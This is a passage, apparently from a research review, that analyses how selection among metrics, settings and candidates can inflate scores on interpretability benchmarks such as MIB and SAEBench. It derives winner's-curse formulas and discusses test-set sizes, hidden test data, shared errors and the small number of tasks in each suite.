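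When a benchmark reports several scores, luck can easily produce an improvement that a paper could present as its main result. Suppose a new SAE is exactly as good as the old one, and each metric has a 5% chance of showing a clear improvement by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one improvement is 34% with eight metrics and 64% with twenty. Scores for the same metric at neighbouring settings are closely related, so the true figure for twenty is lower. Chanin found that the metrics rank similar SAEs almost independently of each other, so the risk is greatest when researchers compare those.

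This selection becomes adaptive when the choice of metric affects what researchers build next. Suppose a researcher changes her training method to improve SCR, but reconstruction improves instead. She keeps the change and presents reconstruction as the main result. Another group then builds on her method and presents a third metric as its main result. Each method clearly beats the previous best on some metric, so the habit of ignoring small gains doesn't prevent this kind of selection.

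### How far the result carries over

The evidence from ImageNet and most Kaggle contests concerns benchmarks where researchers mainly compete on one score. Allouah and Duchi point out that the ImageNet results don't show that reuse is safe when developers draw on many task-specific comparisons. Interpretability researchers therefore can't assume that reacting only to clear improvements protects them from overfitting as well as it protects researchers who compete on one score.

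The theorem describes the worst case, so a suite with eight metrics is not necessarily badly overfitted already. The more alarming half of the theorem requires freely chosen blends of criteria. An author who leads with one metric at a time is closer to the milder case, in which eight metrics allow about eight times as many records as one. The number of evaluations matters too. Ignoring constants, √k is about 70 times as large as log k for a million submissions but only about twice as large for a hundred.

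Researchers can reduce the risk by naming their main metric before they evaluate anything. If they adjust their method only in response to that metric, the risk is the same as with a single score, however many others the suite reports. Publishing the other scores lets readers see the trade-offs, but the protection weakens if researchers also use those scores to adjust the method. Allouah and Duchi note that restricting comparisons leaves some users unable to compare models on the tasks they care about.

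They suggest measuring how much overfitting actually happens by tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains hold up on fresh data. This may be easier for interpretability suites than for language model leaderboards, because fewer groups use the suites.

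## Tasks, test sizes, settings and participants in interpretability suites

Interpretability suites typically have about a thousand test examples per task, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, and one task in MIB has only 50. MIB is unusual in hiding part of its test data. A researcher can adjust about a dozen settings before reporting a score. But few people compete on these suites. A 2025 contest based on MIB drew four teams, while every Kaggle contest in Roelofs and colleagues' study had at least 1,000 submissions.

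In late 2026, Barez and colleagues found that interpretability still lacked widely accepted benchmarks. Researchers optimise different methods for different goals, such as reconstruction for SAEs and faithfulness for circuits, so the improvements they report are often hard to compare.

### The main suites

MIB scores circuits and other ways of locating what a model computes, and SAEBench scores SAEs. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact in a model without disturbing related ones. For example, a method should be able to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer about the language Parisians speak stays French. InterpBench consists of small transformers with known circuits, so researchers can check a proposed circuit against the known one. CausalGym, from 2024, uses grammar tasks to test whether changing a model's activations changes its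 next word as expected. AxBench, from 2025, tests how well methods detect a concept in a model and steer the model's text towards it.

No suite from 2026 has replaced these, but researchers still build evaluations from the same parts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) combines InterpBench models with four language model tasks, and uses 100 validation prompts, 100 held-out prompts and 30 random seeds. The table compares the four suites that share tasks or models.

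| Suite | Tasks and models | Metrics | Test examples | Hidden test data | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIB, circuits | 4 tasks, 4 language models and an InterpBench model | 2, plus 1 for the InterpBench model | 50 to 1,188 per task | Yes | 3 teams in 2025 |
| MIB, causal variables | The same 4 tasks and RAVEL | 1 | 50 to 1,188 per task | Yes, but only one test set listed for RAVEL | 1 team in 2025 |
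| SAEBench | 2 main language models | 8 | 1,000 for each of 35 probing tasks, 3,000 for RAVEL | None | Several papers on new SAEs |
| RAVEL | Facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other things | 2, averaged | 1,000 in MIB, 3,000 in SAEBench | None | MIB, SAEBench |
| InterpBench | Transformers with known circuits | Match with the true circuit | 100 held-out prompts in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* | None | MIB, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* |

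Counting the users of one suite understates how often researchers reuse its tasks, because the suites share tasks. Indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model has to work out that John gave the apple to Mary, appears in MIB, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, and among the ten replication tasks in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an evaluation of interpretability research. All four language model tasks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* are also among those ten. Mueller and colleagues' warning about hill-climbing therefore also applies to new suites that include old tasks.

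### MIB's tasks and test sets

Besides IOI, MIB's tasks are adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. The colour questions need no outside knowledge, because each one first states the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The four language models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. MIB uses only the combinations of task and model in which the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, which leaves 11 in the circuit track.

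Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list the size of each part of the data.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
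| Science questions, challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 (one test set) | |

Leaving out RAVEL, MIB has 4,824 public test examples and as many private ones, so the suite as a whole is not tiny. The exception is the multiple-choice task, which has only 50 test examples and only 50 validation examples for researchers who want to tune on those instead.

MIB calls part of the test data private because entrants never see it. They upload their circuits, and the organisers run the evaluation. But the scores go on a public leaderboard, so entrants still get feedback on the hidden examples, much as Kaggle contestants do on a public test set. The main protection for these examples is a limit of two submissions a week, which BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) set out in its rules. The rules encouraged entrants to prototype on the public validation and test sets,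 where they could run unlimited evaluations.

### How MIB scores circuits

Faithfulness, the score for a single circuit, is 1 for the whole network and 0 when every component is overwritten. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit a method proposes when it may keep a share k of the network's connections. MIB's two summary scores are then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

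The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit scores well on CPR if it does the task well, and on CMD if it behaves like the full model, including the model's weaknesses. If f is 1.5 over half the range and 0.5 over the other half, the CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect copy of the model, but the CMD is 0.5.

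Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components weaken the model's preference for the right answer, and leaving them out strengthens it. In the 2025 contest, one method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI with GPT-2. No single series of circuits can produce both scores, because the CMD can't be smaller than the difference between the CPR and 1. The entrants must have selected different circuits for each metric, so a researcher can tune for either one separately.

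MIB approximates each area from nine circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the connections) and the full network. Averaging over nine sizes protects less against a lucky choice of size than one might expect, because most of a method's score depends on two fairly large circuits. If the points are joined by straight lines, the 50% circuit gets 40% of the weight and the 20% circuit gets 20%. The full network, whose faithfulness is always 1, gets another 25%, and the seven smaller circuits share the remaining 15%. The scores of random circuits fit this calculation. A circuit that recovers nothing until it includes the whole network should have a CMD of 0.75, and MIB's random baseline scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

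Another metric applies only to the InterpBench model. Mueller and colleagues explain that nobody knows the best faithfulness a circuit could have in an ordinary language model, so they added this model, whose true connections they know. The metric measures how well a method ranks those connections above the others. None of the 2025 entrants has a score on this metric.

### How MIB scores causal variables

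In the other track, a method has to find where a model keeps one particular piece of information, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The method names a layer and a set of features, which may be single activations, learned directions or SAE directions. To test the claim, MIB does the following:

1. It runs the model on one question and records the named features.
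2. It runs the model on a second question but overwrites those features with the recorded values.
3. It checks whether the answer changes as it should. If the features really hold the position of the right answer, and that position was C in the first question, the model should now choose whatever is at C in the second.

The score is the share of examples with the expected outcome, so the usual formula for its standard error applies unless similarities between examples make their outcomes correlated.

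Arad and colleagues report each method's average score over layers and its score at its best layer, and the choice between the two can reverse a ranking. On the multiple-choice task in Gemma-2, for the variable that holds the answer itself, a trained method called distributed alignment search averages 95% and copying all the activations averages 61%. At their best layers, the trained method gets 97% and copying all the activations gets 100%. Picking the best layer by its score is also a form of selection, and the multiple-choice task has little data to select on.

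### SAEBench and RAVEL

SAEBench's test sets are larger than MIB's smallest, but its tasks cover few concepts. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no probing tasks with 1,000 test examples each, but all 35 tasks come from five datasets. The metric for spurious correlation removal also uses 1,000 test examples and eight pairs of classes, such as professors and nurses, but it covers only two unwanted cues, gender and sentiment. More test examples would make the score more precise for those two cues without showing how well an SAE separates other concepts. Karvonen and colleagues list the small number of labelled concepts as a cause of noise.

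Their version of RAVEL trains a mask on 7,000 examples to pick out the relevant SAE directions, then tests it on 3,000. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. If a method changes the country 80% of the time and preserves the language 90%, it scores 85%. The examples come from at most 500 entities, so many share a city or person and are not independent.

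The unlearning metric involves tuning on test questions by design. It measures whether switching off some SAE directions makes a model forget dangerous biology while keeping its other knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues try 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, discard any that reduce accuracy on unrelated subjects too much, and report the lowest biology accuracy among the rest, on the same questions they used to choose it. They do this for every SAE, so it needn't favour any SAE design. But each result is still the best of up to 16 noisy scores, so an SAE whose scores vary more will benefit more.

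Anyone can run SAEBench on their own computer, and nobody counts the evaluations. A full evaluation of one SAE takes about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup. One researcher with one card could evaluate about 13 SAEs a day, or more than 1,000 in three months.

### Settings a researcher can adjust

Researchers make most of these choices before computing the final score, and a published result often shows only the options they kept. The table lists the main choices, with examples from SAEBench and MIB.

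| Choice | Examples of options |
|---|---|
| Layer of the model | Layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B in one public series of SAEs |
| SAE design | 7 designs |
| Dictionary size (width) | About 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 directions |
| Sparsity | About 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640 active directions at a time |
| Number of directions kept or deleted | 1, 2 or 5 for probing, 5 to 500 for removing a concept |
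| Steering strength | Multipliers of 25, 50, 100 or 200 in the unlearning metric |
| Units of a circuit | Whole components or single connections |
| Type of ablation (how to overwrite a component) | With zero, an average, or its value on an altered input |
| Altered input (counterfactual) | Fixed for each example in MIB |
| Method for scoring connections | Several approximations of what happens when a connection is overwritten |
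| Rule for selecting connections | Highest scores, largest scores of either sign, or a mixture |

Three layers, seven designs, three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity give 378 possible SAEs for one language model, even with a fixed learning rate. Many of these would behave alike, so they offer fewer than 378 independent chances of a lucky score.

The suites limit some of this freedom. MIB fixes the altered inputs and the circuit sizes. Karvonen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of sparsities with comparable baselines, which makes it harder to present one lucky setting as an improvement. In their comparison, they trained all the designs on the same data in the same order and held other settings fixed. A researcher who proposes a new design has a reason to tune it more carefully than the old ones, and Fregonara and colleagues' experiment showed that unequal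 tuning can easily change how methods rank.

### Counting the choices in one submission

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, entered MIB's circuit track with methods that combine existing ways of scoring connections. Arad and colleagues' summary gives enough detail for a minimum count:

- The parallel version merges the scores from three existing methods. The team tried four ways to merge them (the mean, a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum) and found that the mean worked best.
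- The sequential version uses the scores from one fast method as the starting point for a slower one.
- The hybrid version averages the three fast methods and the slower one.

That makes at least six versions, three of which appear in the results. The team has scores for three combinations of task and model. Testing all six versions on each combination would take 18 evaluations and produce 36 numbers, a CPR and a CMD for each evaluation. The true count is probably higher, because the weighted average can use different weights and the slower method has its own training settings.

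Even so, this is a small search. Fregonara and colleagues tried 30 configurations in every run, and Cendra and colleagues tried 200. The six versions also share much of their input, so their scores should be correlated. If the team compared the merging rules on public data, those comparisons used no queries to the private set.

### The 2025 shared task

The contest ran from mid-May to the beginning of August 2025 as part of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Three teams entered a total of eight methods in the circuit track, and a fourth team entered two in the causal variable track. With two submissions a week for 11 weeks, each team could have made about two dozen submissions, so together they queried the private test set fewer than 100 times.

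Entrants could choose which models and tasks to submit, and many cells in the results are empty. The three circuit teams all have CPR scores on only three of the 11 combinations:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MIB baseline in each column | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
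| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Private test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

The hybrid ensemble leads in all three columns, but its lead over the baseline on multiple choice is only 0.03 with 50 examples. Arad and colleagues give no error bars, so there is little reason to treat that lead as a real difference. On a different metric, CMD, improved edge selection is slightly ahead of the hybrid ensemble in both IOI columns, and Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

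The result is clearer in the other track, where the entrants' simpler method beat distributed alignment search on RAVEL with Llama-3.1. It led by 9 to 12 points for all three variables, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 examples. On the addition task, it scored a point lower. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods of this kind can find variables that the model doesn't use. That is a problem with the metric's validity rather than overfitting to the test set.

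Arad and colleagues said the leaderboard would stay open after the contest. The following year, the workshop announced a reproducibility challenge instead of repeating the MIB task (BlackboxNLP, 2026). The challenge invites researchers to recheck published results by strengthening baselines, removing parts of a method or trying other models and data.

The White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest in a neighbouring field, shows how organisers can handle small test sets and frequent submissions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched it with the competition platform AIcrowd and a prize pool of at least $100,000. Contestants predict the behaviour of randomly initialised networks from their weights, using less computation than running the networks on many inputs would take. AIcrowd's *problem setup* distinguishes this task from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to understand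 what the parts of a network represent.

In the first phase, each submission ran on 50 public and 50 private networks. A team could make 50 submissions a day, later reduced to 10, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). At the original rate, one team could make more submissions in two days than all four MIB teams could in the whole 2025 contest. However, the scores on these networks don't decide the prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* explains that each team selects up to two submissions, which the organisers run on newly generated networks. They generate enough networks to tell close competitors apart reliably. Tuning to the 50 public networks therefore gains a team nothing in the final ranking. This design works because the organisers can generate as many networks as they need. IOI sentences can be generated almost as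 freely, but science questions that people have to write cannot.

### Does a small community help?

A small community has the advantage of making fewer queries. Its winning score is also likely to owe less to luck. If ten equally good methods have independent errors, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, compared with 3.2 for a thousand methods. MIB's hidden data have been used far less than the test data in most Kaggle contests, and two submissions a week leave little room for tuning to the leaderboard.

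This advantage applies only to queries that go through a leaderboard. One group with a downloaded test set can make as many queries as a large community, and it remembers all the results. The number of groups is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone has tuned to SAEBench or to MIB's public data.

The groups also overlap. The ensemble paper and the entry in the causal variable track have nine authors each and share eight of them, so the four teams came from closer to three separate groups. Four of the seven people who entered the improved edge selection method (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also co-wrote MIB, and two of those four, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, co-wrote the findings paper that reports the contest's results. Similarly, at least five of the seven SAE designs that SAEBench compares share an author with SAEBench, including the Matryoshka design, which did best on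 most metrics.

None of this suggests that anyone cheated. The people who know a field well enough to build a benchmark often also develop its methods, and they may be the first to notice when a metric fails. David Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, later published a critical audit of SAE benchmarks. One of the SAEBench authors' own designs also came second to last at reconstruction when few directions were active. But people who build a suite choose its tasks and metrics with particular methods in mind, and they may already know what scores well before anyone else uses it. A hidden test set does not protect against this kind of tuning, because the tuning happens before anyone submits.

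Interpretability suites have few outsiders who could catch an inflated result. On a popular benchmark, rivals have a reason to rerun a winning method on new data, so someone will probably notice quickly if a gain fails to carry over. When only three or four groups take part, a lucky result may remain the best known for years and shape what the others build. BlackboxNLP says it set up the 2026 challenge because replication work in interpretability often lacks a suitable venue. A small community makes fewer queries to a hidden test set, but any overfitting that does occur is harder to discover.

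## How much inflation small suites could produce

Nobody has measured how much selection inflates scores on interpretability suites, but a short calculation can illustrate the possible size of the effect. Suppose a researcher scores 30 methods with accuracies of around 80% and reports the best one. Luck adds about 8 points to the winner's score if the test set has 50 examples, about half a point if it has 1,000, and 0.06 points if it has 10,000. These figures depend on how much the methods really differ and how often they make the same mistakes. They also include only the luck that comes from the choice of examples, and for a suite with four or five tasks, the choice of tasks can matter more.

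### Deriving the formula

Suppose the researcher has k candidates, which are the methods or settings they might report, and that the candidates' true accuracies follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation t. Each candidate's score is its true accuracy plus an independent error with standard deviation s, the standard error from the formula for accuracies.

The calculation also uses m(k), the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 2.04 for 30 and 2.75 for 200. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that if two candidates are equally good, the higher score is too high by exactly s/√π on average, or about 0.56s.

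The inflation then follows in four steps:

1. Independent variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²).
2. The best of k scores is therefore m(k)·√(s² + t²) above μ on average.
3. Part of any score's distance from μ is quality and part is luck. On average, luck accounts for a share s²/(s² + t²).
4. Multiplying the distance in step 2 by the share in step 3 gives the winner's expected inflation:

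$$\text{inflation} = m(k)\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}$$

Step 3 is a standard result in Bayesian statistics. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving prompts, uses the complementary share, t²/(s² + t²), to discount the gains of prompts that won a comparison. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested this kind of discount on simulated experiments. The discounted estimates were right on average, even among experiments selected for high results, as long as the assumed μ and t were correct.

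### The worked example

With 50 examples and 80% accuracy, the standard error s is 5.7 points. Suppose the standard deviation of the true scores, t, is also 5.7 points, so that noise and real differences are equally large. The best of 30 scores is then expected to be 16.4 points above the average, and half of that, 8.2 points, is luck.

The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes, numbers of candidates and values of t. All entries are in percentage points.

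| Test examples | Noise (s) | 5 candidates, t = 5.7 | 30 candidates, t = 5.7 | 200 candidates, t = 5.7 | 30 candidates, t = 2 | 30 candidates, t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 30 candidates to 200 raises it by only a third, and five are enough to produce 4.6 points on 50 examples.

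The spread in quality matters most on large test sets. If all the candidates are equally good, inflation falls with the square root of the number of examples, as *The Capability Frontier* (2026) shows for choosing among language models. Going from 50 to 10,000 examples would then cut inflation by a factor of 14. With t = 5.7, the same change cuts it by a factor of about 140. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) may help explain the faster drop. It splits selection bias into the contributions of successive examples, and an example contributes only if it could still change which candidate has the highest score. When candidates differ in quality, one soon builds a large lead, and later examples add almost nothing to the bias.

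This affects how large a test set needs to be, and *SOTA or Luck?* gives a rule for choosing the size when the candidates are equally good. Keeping the inflation below 1 point with 30 independent candidates at 80% accuracy takes about 6,700 examples. With t = 5.7, about 550 are enough. The 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest would cover both cases.

### Checks on the bell curve and the size of the effect

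The estimate in the 50-example row is somewhat too high because accuracies can't exceed 100%. The winner in the worked example would score about 96%, which leaves little room for further luck. If the true accuracies follow a beta distribution (which stays between 0 and 100%) with the same average and spread, the inflation is about 6.8 points instead of 8.1. The error can be larger. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) compared a bell-curve model with the actual inflation on small test sets and found that the model's estimates were up to 16 times too high. In three comparisons where all eight candidates had accuracies above 95%, the model predicted nearly 8 points of inflation, but the actual inflation was just over 2.

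On the other hand, the formula covers only one round of selection. A researcher who then tunes variations of the winner on the same examples can inflate the score further, so the formula isn't an upper bound.

Estimates of inflation on real leaderboards depend heavily on the assumptions. *SOTA or Luck?* analysed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, when it had 173 entries and the leaders scored 79.2%. If all the entries were equally good and made independent mistakes, the top score would be about 4.9 points too high. *SOTA or Luck?* resampled the real tasks and estimated an inflation of only 0.9 points. Across 14 language model benchmarks, its estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and half were above 1 point.

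The tuning experiment by Fregonara and colleagues provides another check. They chose among 30 configurations using 750 MRPC examples, where the standard error was 1.35 points, and found an average inflation of 1.28 points. The formula gives the same figure if t is 2.6 points, a plausible spread for randomly chosen hyperparameters. Shared mistakes between configurations would also lower the inflation, so the match doesn't show that t was 2.6.

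### Candidates that share their errors

Errors that all candidates share don't change the ranking, so only the noise that differs between candidates causes selection bias. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation r, the formula still holds with s² replaced by (1 − r)s².

In the 50-example case, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from 8.1 points to 4.7, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.1, which is equivalent to having ten times as many examples. The average similarity of 85% that Mania and colleagues found between ImageNet models would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 for methods with 80% accuracy. Settings of a single interpretability method are probably more alike than those models.

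Some evidence comes from Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), who studied a family of methods called edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. These methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection in a network matters, instead of overwriting connections one at a time. The researchers measured a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full model's. They tried seven combinations of settings on a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a year later than a given one. Six of the resulting circuits had errors of 19% or 20%, and the seventh had 41%.

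A researcher choosing among the six could therefore gain at most about a point. But the circuits were very different. When two of the six were each compared with the most typical circuit, less than a tenth of the connections in either circuit appeared in both. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the same task by varying the settings, and only seven connections appeared in more than 80% of them. So a score can barely change even when the explanation is unstable. This is mainly a problem of metric validity, and a larger test set would not necessarily fix it.

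### How noisy circuit scores are

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much circuit error varies with the data. They resampled the original dataset 100 times and repeated the whole circuit search on each new dataset. For the search they used EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), an improved version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the original input and the altered one. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the variances they report.

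| Model | Task | Average circuit error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Later year | 21% | 2.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Indirect object (IOI) | 66% | 5.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject-verb agreement | 80% | 3.2 points |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object (IOI) | 11% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 8% | 2.2 points |

An error rate measured on roughly 90 to 360 independent examples would vary by about as much. If 30 independent candidates had this much noise and a spread in quality of 5.7 points, choosing the one with the lowest measured error would make its error look 1.6 to 6.8 points lower than it is. This range is rough because the standard deviations combine noise from finding the circuit with noise from scoring it, and real candidates share some of both.

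Resampling one dataset can also miss larger differences between datasets. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average error was 66% under resampling but 15% on newly generated IOI data. This difference probably has more to do with the two sources of data than with resampling, because in Méloux and colleagues' comparison of settings, the error was also about 65% for most settings without resampling. They, however, take the high error under resampling as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data.

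Faithfulness, the main score for circuits in MIB, is a ratio and, unlike an error rate, can exceed 100%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-scored a well-known circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 that had originally scored 87%. Depending on how they overwrote the rest of the network, the typical score could rise well above 100%, and it also changed with the number of sentences used to compute the replacement values. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same procedure. A researcher who is free to choose the procedure can therefore change the score by far more than sampling noise would.

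Scores for individual sentences varied widely even with a fixed procedure, with the middle half spanning up to 50 points. If the scores were normally distributed, a 50-point span would imply a standard deviation of about 37 points, close to the 40 points for a single right-or-wrong answer at 80% accuracy. The mean score over fifty sentences would then have a standard error of about 5 points, much as in the worked example.

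However, the scores for individual sentences don't follow a bell curve. Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores of tens of thousands of percent. Each score is the circuit's preference for the right answer divided by the full model's, so it can become huge when the full model barely prefers the right answer. For example, suppose the full model's preferences on two sentences are 4 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratios are 75% and 10,000%, which average about 5,000%. Averaging the preferences before dividing gives 99.8%. Miller and colleagues found that the order of these two steps also makes a substantial difference on real data.

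### Fifty questions in MIB

MIB's results suggest that its scores are less noisy than these figures imply. Mueller and colleagues scored their baseline methods on both the public and the private test sets. The multiple-choice task has 50 questions in each set. Excluding random circuits and one method whose columns don't match, 23 combinations of method and model have a CMD score (circuit-model distance, where 0 is best) for this task in both tables. The two scores differ by at most 0.01 in 18 combinations and by at most 0.06 in the others. By comparison, two accuracies of around 80%, measured on separate sets of 50 questions, would typically differ by about 6 percentage points.

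These differences imply a standard deviation of about 0.017 for a single CMD score. The best of 30 equally good and independent candidates would then look about 0.03 better than it is. The leads in the 2025 contest are also small. For this task and Qwen-2.5, Arad and colleagues report a CMD of 0.04 for the hybrid ensemble and 0.05 for the best baseline.

One likely reason for the low noise is that the questions are all about the colours of objects, so a second set of 50 would test nearly the same thing. The scores are precise for this kind of question, but they are weak evidence of how a method would do on others.

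### Effective sample size

Similar examples can also make a large test set less informative than it looks. Suppose the examples come in groups of c, such as sentences built from the same template, and that errors within a group have correlation w. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent examples that would give the same precision, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(c-1)\,w}$$

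Mueller and colleagues built MIB's IOI sentences from 43 templates, which they divided among the training, validation, public and private data. If the split was even, the 1,000 private sentences come from about 11 templates, about 91 from each. A within-template correlation of only 0.1 would make those 1,000 sentences as informative as 100 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.01 would make them as informative as about 530. In the worked example with 30 candidates, the inflation would rise from 0.56 points to 4.7 with the higher correlation and to 1.0 with the lower.

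Nobody has published this correlation for MIB, but sentence structure does affect faithfulness. In the circuit that Miller and colleagues re-scored, faithfulness was consistently higher when the giver's name came first ("John and Mary") than when it came second. A template contributes to selection bias only if it favours some candidates over others, rather than being equally hard for all of them.

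### Tasks as the thing sampled

A whole task can favour one method just as a template can. Suppose a suite has T tasks with n examples each, and that a method's true accuracy varies between tasks with standard deviation b. If v is the standard deviation of a single answer, which is 40 points at 80% accuracy, the variance of the method's average score is

$$\frac{b^2}{T}+\frac{v^2}{Tn}$$

Adding examples shrinks only the second term. The table gives the standard error, the square root of this variance, for b = 10 points. MIB has four tasks, and SAEBench's probing tasks come from five datasets. The value 113 represents a much broader suite.

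| Tasks | 50 examples each | 1,000 examples each | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.7 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 5.1 points | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 113 | 1.1 points | 0.95 points | 0.94 points |

Four tasks with 1,000 examples each give a standard error of 5 points. Spreading about the same total number of examples over 113 tasks, with 35 each, reduces the standard error to 1.1 points.

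A spread of 10 points is an assumption, but MIB's results suggest it is realistic. Some tasks are harder for every method, so the relevant quantity is how much the difference between two methods changes from task to task, not how much raw scores change. The table compares two versions of EAP-IG on Llama-3.1. One interpolates between the original and altered inputs, and the other interpolates between activations inside the network. The scores are CMDs, so lower is better.

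| Task | Inputs, public | Inputs, private | Activations, public | Activations, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (IOI) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Science questions, challenge | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The two methods are practically tied on the first three tasks, but the input version is far better on science questions. The private scores show almost exactly the same pattern, so the choice of examples can't be the cause. The difference between the methods has a standard deviation of about 0.10 across the five rows. On the public data, the input version leads by 0.07 on average, with a standard error of about 0.04 if the rows are independent samples of possible tasks. The two sets of science questions come from the same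 source, so the true uncertainty is larger. We can't tell from these data which method would do better on a new task.

### Two views of what a suite measures

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what the suite is for. On one view, a suite measures performance only on its own tasks. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and someone who cares about exactly these tasks has no reason to treat them as a random sample. Mueller and colleagues also didn't choose the tasks at random. They picked two because others had studied them extensively and two because others hadn't. On this view, the term b²/T drops out, and 1,000 examples per task are plenty.

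On the other view, the tasks represent others that nobody has tried yet. This fits how researchers use the results, since a paper that introduces a method usually recommends it for finding circuits in general. Mueller and colleagues conclude that MIB's results increase their confidence that the field has made real progress, which is a claim about more than four tasks. They also write that new models and tasks could help verify earlier advances.

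When a researcher uses a small suite to pick the best of many candidates, the winner's score overstates its accuracy on new tasks far more than its accuracy on the suite's own tasks. Suppose there are 30 candidates and four tasks with 1,000 examples each, with a spread of 5.7 points in the candidates' general quality and 10 points in how well each candidate suits a particular task. The winner's average score then overstates its accuracy on those four tasks by about 0.1 points, but overstates its accuracy on new tasks of the same general kind by 6.8 points. With 113 tasks, the overstatement for new tasks falls to about 0.3 points.

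The first view is right for claims about the suite's own tasks, but broader claims need the second, even though the tasks aren't a random sample. Researchers developed many methods on familiar tasks, so picking those tasks probably makes the estimate for new ones too optimistic.

### What hidden test data remove

The formula assumes that the researcher reports the same score she selected on, so the reported score carries the full inflation. If she selects on public data and reports the winner's score on private data, the inflation doesn't carry over. *The random analyst* (2026) treats these cases as the two ends of a scale. In between, the errors in the two scores are partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 and equally noisy scores, half of the inflation carries over. The paper adds that searching through a very large number of candidates can amplify the effect of even a tiny correlation.

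Limiting submissions to the private set does little to reduce this inflation, because each team in the 2025 contest could still have scored about two dozen candidates. On 50 right-or-wrong questions, the formula gives an inflation of about 7.8 points for the best of 24, compared with 8.1 for the best of 30. The limit mainly prevents attacks and long chains of tuning, which need far more queries. It protects the multiple-choice task only if teams choose their candidates using other data and submit few of them.

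Private examples also can't reveal that a method merely suits the tasks in the suite, because they come from those same tasks. In the case with four tasks and 30 candidates, they would remove only about 0.1 of the 6.8 points of inflation.

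## What audits of sparse autoencoder benchmarks have found

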